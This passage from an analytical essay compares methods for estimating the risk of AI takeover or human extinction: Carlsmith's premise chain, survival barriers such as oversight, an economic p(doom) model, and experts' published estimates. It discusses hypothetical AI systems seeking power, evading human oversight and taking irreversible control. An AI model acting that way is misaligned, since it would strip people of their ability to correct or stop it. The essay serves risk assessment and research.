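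A second fault is to treat linked steps as independent, as in Steckler's argument about the obstacles to an AI seizing weapons. For example, if there is a 50% chance overall that an AI seeks power and a 50% chance overall that people fail to stop it, multiplying the two gives 25%.

Now suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each step has an 80% chance, because developers have little time to test the AI and governments have little time to respond. If it is slow, each has a 20% chance. The probability of both is

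0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

Treating the two steps as independent can make the overall probability too low, but it can also make it too high. Suppose half of possible futures contain many early, obvious failures. In those, an AI has an 80% chance of seeking power, but people are alert and have only a 20% chance of failing to stop it. In the other half, the AI has a 20% chance of seeking power and people have an 80% chance of failing to stop it. The probability of both steps is then 16%, whereas multiplying the average chance of each step, 50%, gives 25%.

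Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the first example, learning that the AI seeks power makes fast progress more likely and raises the probability of the second step from 50% to 68%. In the second example, it lowers that probability to 32%. The method is hard to apply because it is difficult to imagine fully what else would be different in a world where four unlikely-sounding things had already happened.

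In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates objects to using a single number for each step. Bates treats the conditional probabilities as wide ranges and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, with the risk more likely than not to be under 3%. To see how ranges can matter, suppose a catastrophe requires two unrelated steps, each equally likely to have a true chance of 10% or 90%. The combined risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. It is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%, and someone who can't tell which case they are in should act on that average.

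### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what would have to go right. They describe four barriers between humanity and destruction, any one of which is enough:

1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
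3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The probability of destruction is the chance that the first of the four barriers fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Because these chances are multiplied, moderate disagreements about each barrier produce much larger disagreements about the total. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% per barrier it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%.

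This is logically close to the six-premise argument restated in terms of survival, because each premise that fails is a way to survive. The two differ in what people treat as the default. A sceptic might give only a 20% chance to any claim that nobody has established. If destruction requires four such claims to be true, the sceptic's estimate of its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but if survival requires at least one of four unestablished barriers to hold, the estimate is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

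If the four barriers are the negations of the four claims, these answers contradict each other, because giving a claim 20% means giving the corresponding barrier 80%. The sceptic who started with 0.16% therefore has to explain why they are so confident in every barrier, and the person who started with 41% has to explain why they doubt every barrier so much. Carlsmith kept the two versions consistent when he restated his premises positively. He gave chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% that things go well at each step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe was still about 95%.

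Cappelen and colleagues use the framing to challenge optimists. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk under 5%, an optimist must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if the plateaus fail. To keep it under 1%, they must be at least 95% confident.

The arguments against the barriers rely partly on a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% over a thousand years, but only 4.3% over the 44 years from 2026 to 2070. The outcome they cover also differs from takeover. It includes extinction, near-extinction and humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes cases where AI rules politically and leaves people free in their private lives. Those cases would count as takeover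 if people hadn't agreed to them and couldn't reverse them.

Leonard Dung replied to Cappelen and colleagues that their method overestimates the risk if they have missed a way for humanity to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if people control none of them. Since a chain of premises can miss ways for humanity to be destroyed, Dung suggests treating the estimate from the chain as a lower bound and the estimate from the survival stories as an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

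Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were willing to add rivalry between AI systems as a fifth survival story, but they doubted it would change much. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you will rarely miss the real one. But that list draws on experience of friends skipping parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. If a fifth survival story had a 30% chance of holding after the other four failed, the 6.25% would fall to 4.4%.

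Dung's bounds also hold only if the input probabilities are accurate. Carlsmith's 5% and this 6.25% concern different outcomes over very different periods, so their closeness is not evidence that the risk lies in a narrow band.

### Growth that depends on a takeover

Economists have built takeover into models of growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They define "doom" as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and calculate its probability as

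p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI can't correct its goals when circumstances change or it discovers harmful side effects.

In this model, takeover means that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This includes cases where people willingly hand over power to save money or keep up with competitors. Growiec and Prettner expect takeover to be irreversible, because AI would improve much faster than people. They also assume that explosive economic growth requires takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth.

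If all four probabilities are 50%, the probability of doom is about 19%, and the probability of the good outcome, in which a friendly AI runs a booming economy, is about 6%. Raising p₂, the takeover assumption, to 100% doubles both, and lowering it to 10% cuts both to a fifth, so their ratio stays the same. If people could regain control in time in half of the bad cases, the probability of doom would halve.

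Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner acting for humanity should accept. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose human wellbeing is 80 today, would be 100 after a friendly takeover and would be 0 after extinction. The planner should then accept a takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 20%. If unlimited wealth could raise wellbeing to 800, even a 90% chance of extinction would be just acceptable. They think wellbeing levels off as people get richer, so their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to build transformative AI if some risk remained.

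The most doubtful assumption seems to be that explosive growth requires takeover. People might supervise AI the way shareholders supervise managers, who make nearly all the decisions but can be dismissed. In the example above, if supervised growth could raise wellbeing to 95, the planner should accept a takeover only when the chance of doom is below 5%. Relaxing the assumption would therefore strengthen the case for caution. The recommendation to spend more on safety also holds if p₂ is low, but not if it is zero, because in the model, AI is dangerous only if it takes over.

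### Estimates from named people

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he gave this estimate after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

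Hubinger's 10% is considerably more pessimistic than Carlsmith's revised 10%, because it covers a decade rather than the 48 years from 2022 to 2070. Spread evenly, Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, compared with about 0.2% for Carlsmith's. Hubinger was also estimating the chance of extinction, which is a narrower outcome than permanent loss of control, although "AI kills all humans" could include people using AI as a weapon.

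It is less clear what Hubinger was assuming. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), the present risk is low and the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". If the 10% is conditional on inadequate safeguards, and there is an even chance that safeguards will be good enough to remove the danger, the overall risk is 5%. If the estimate already accounts for the safeguards people will probably adopt, the overall risk remains 10%.

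Growiec and Prettner took other estimates from a list on PauseAI's website. They note that such figures usually refer to human extinction this century, though people use the term "doom" loosely. The list's figures may predate 2026.

| Person | Estimate | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Not in the list, but MIRI has published the argument |
| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% | Not in the list |
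| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | Not in the list, but *AI 2027* describes one path |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | Not in the list |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Not in the list |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Not in the list |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | Not in the list |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Not in the list, but LeCun argues that AI won't want to dominate |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Over 10% by 2070 | Six stated premises, with probabilities only for the earlier 5% |
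| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% within a decade | Possibly a lack of proper safeguards |

We can't work out how likely somebody thinks an AI takeover is from their estimate of doom, because they may expect a friendly AI to take over. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with a model that has four probabilities. Setting all four to 50% gives roughly Bengio's estimate of doom, while other values give estimates within Amodei's and Musk's ranges. In these three illustrations, the chance of an AI takeover is 25%, 30% and 80%. The economists made up these breakdowns themselves, and they know of no expert who has supplied one for their model.

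Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that journalists and the public will mistake a figure like Hubinger's for an expert estimate. No field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Carlsmith defends using numbers on the grounds that a phrase such as "significant risk" leaves people unable to tell whether they disagree. This defence is stronger for his six numbers than for a single total, because a critic can accept five of them and dispute the sixth.

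Even a forecasting record wouldn't completely solve the problem. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that the forecast may be too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't be alive to be penalised for the error.
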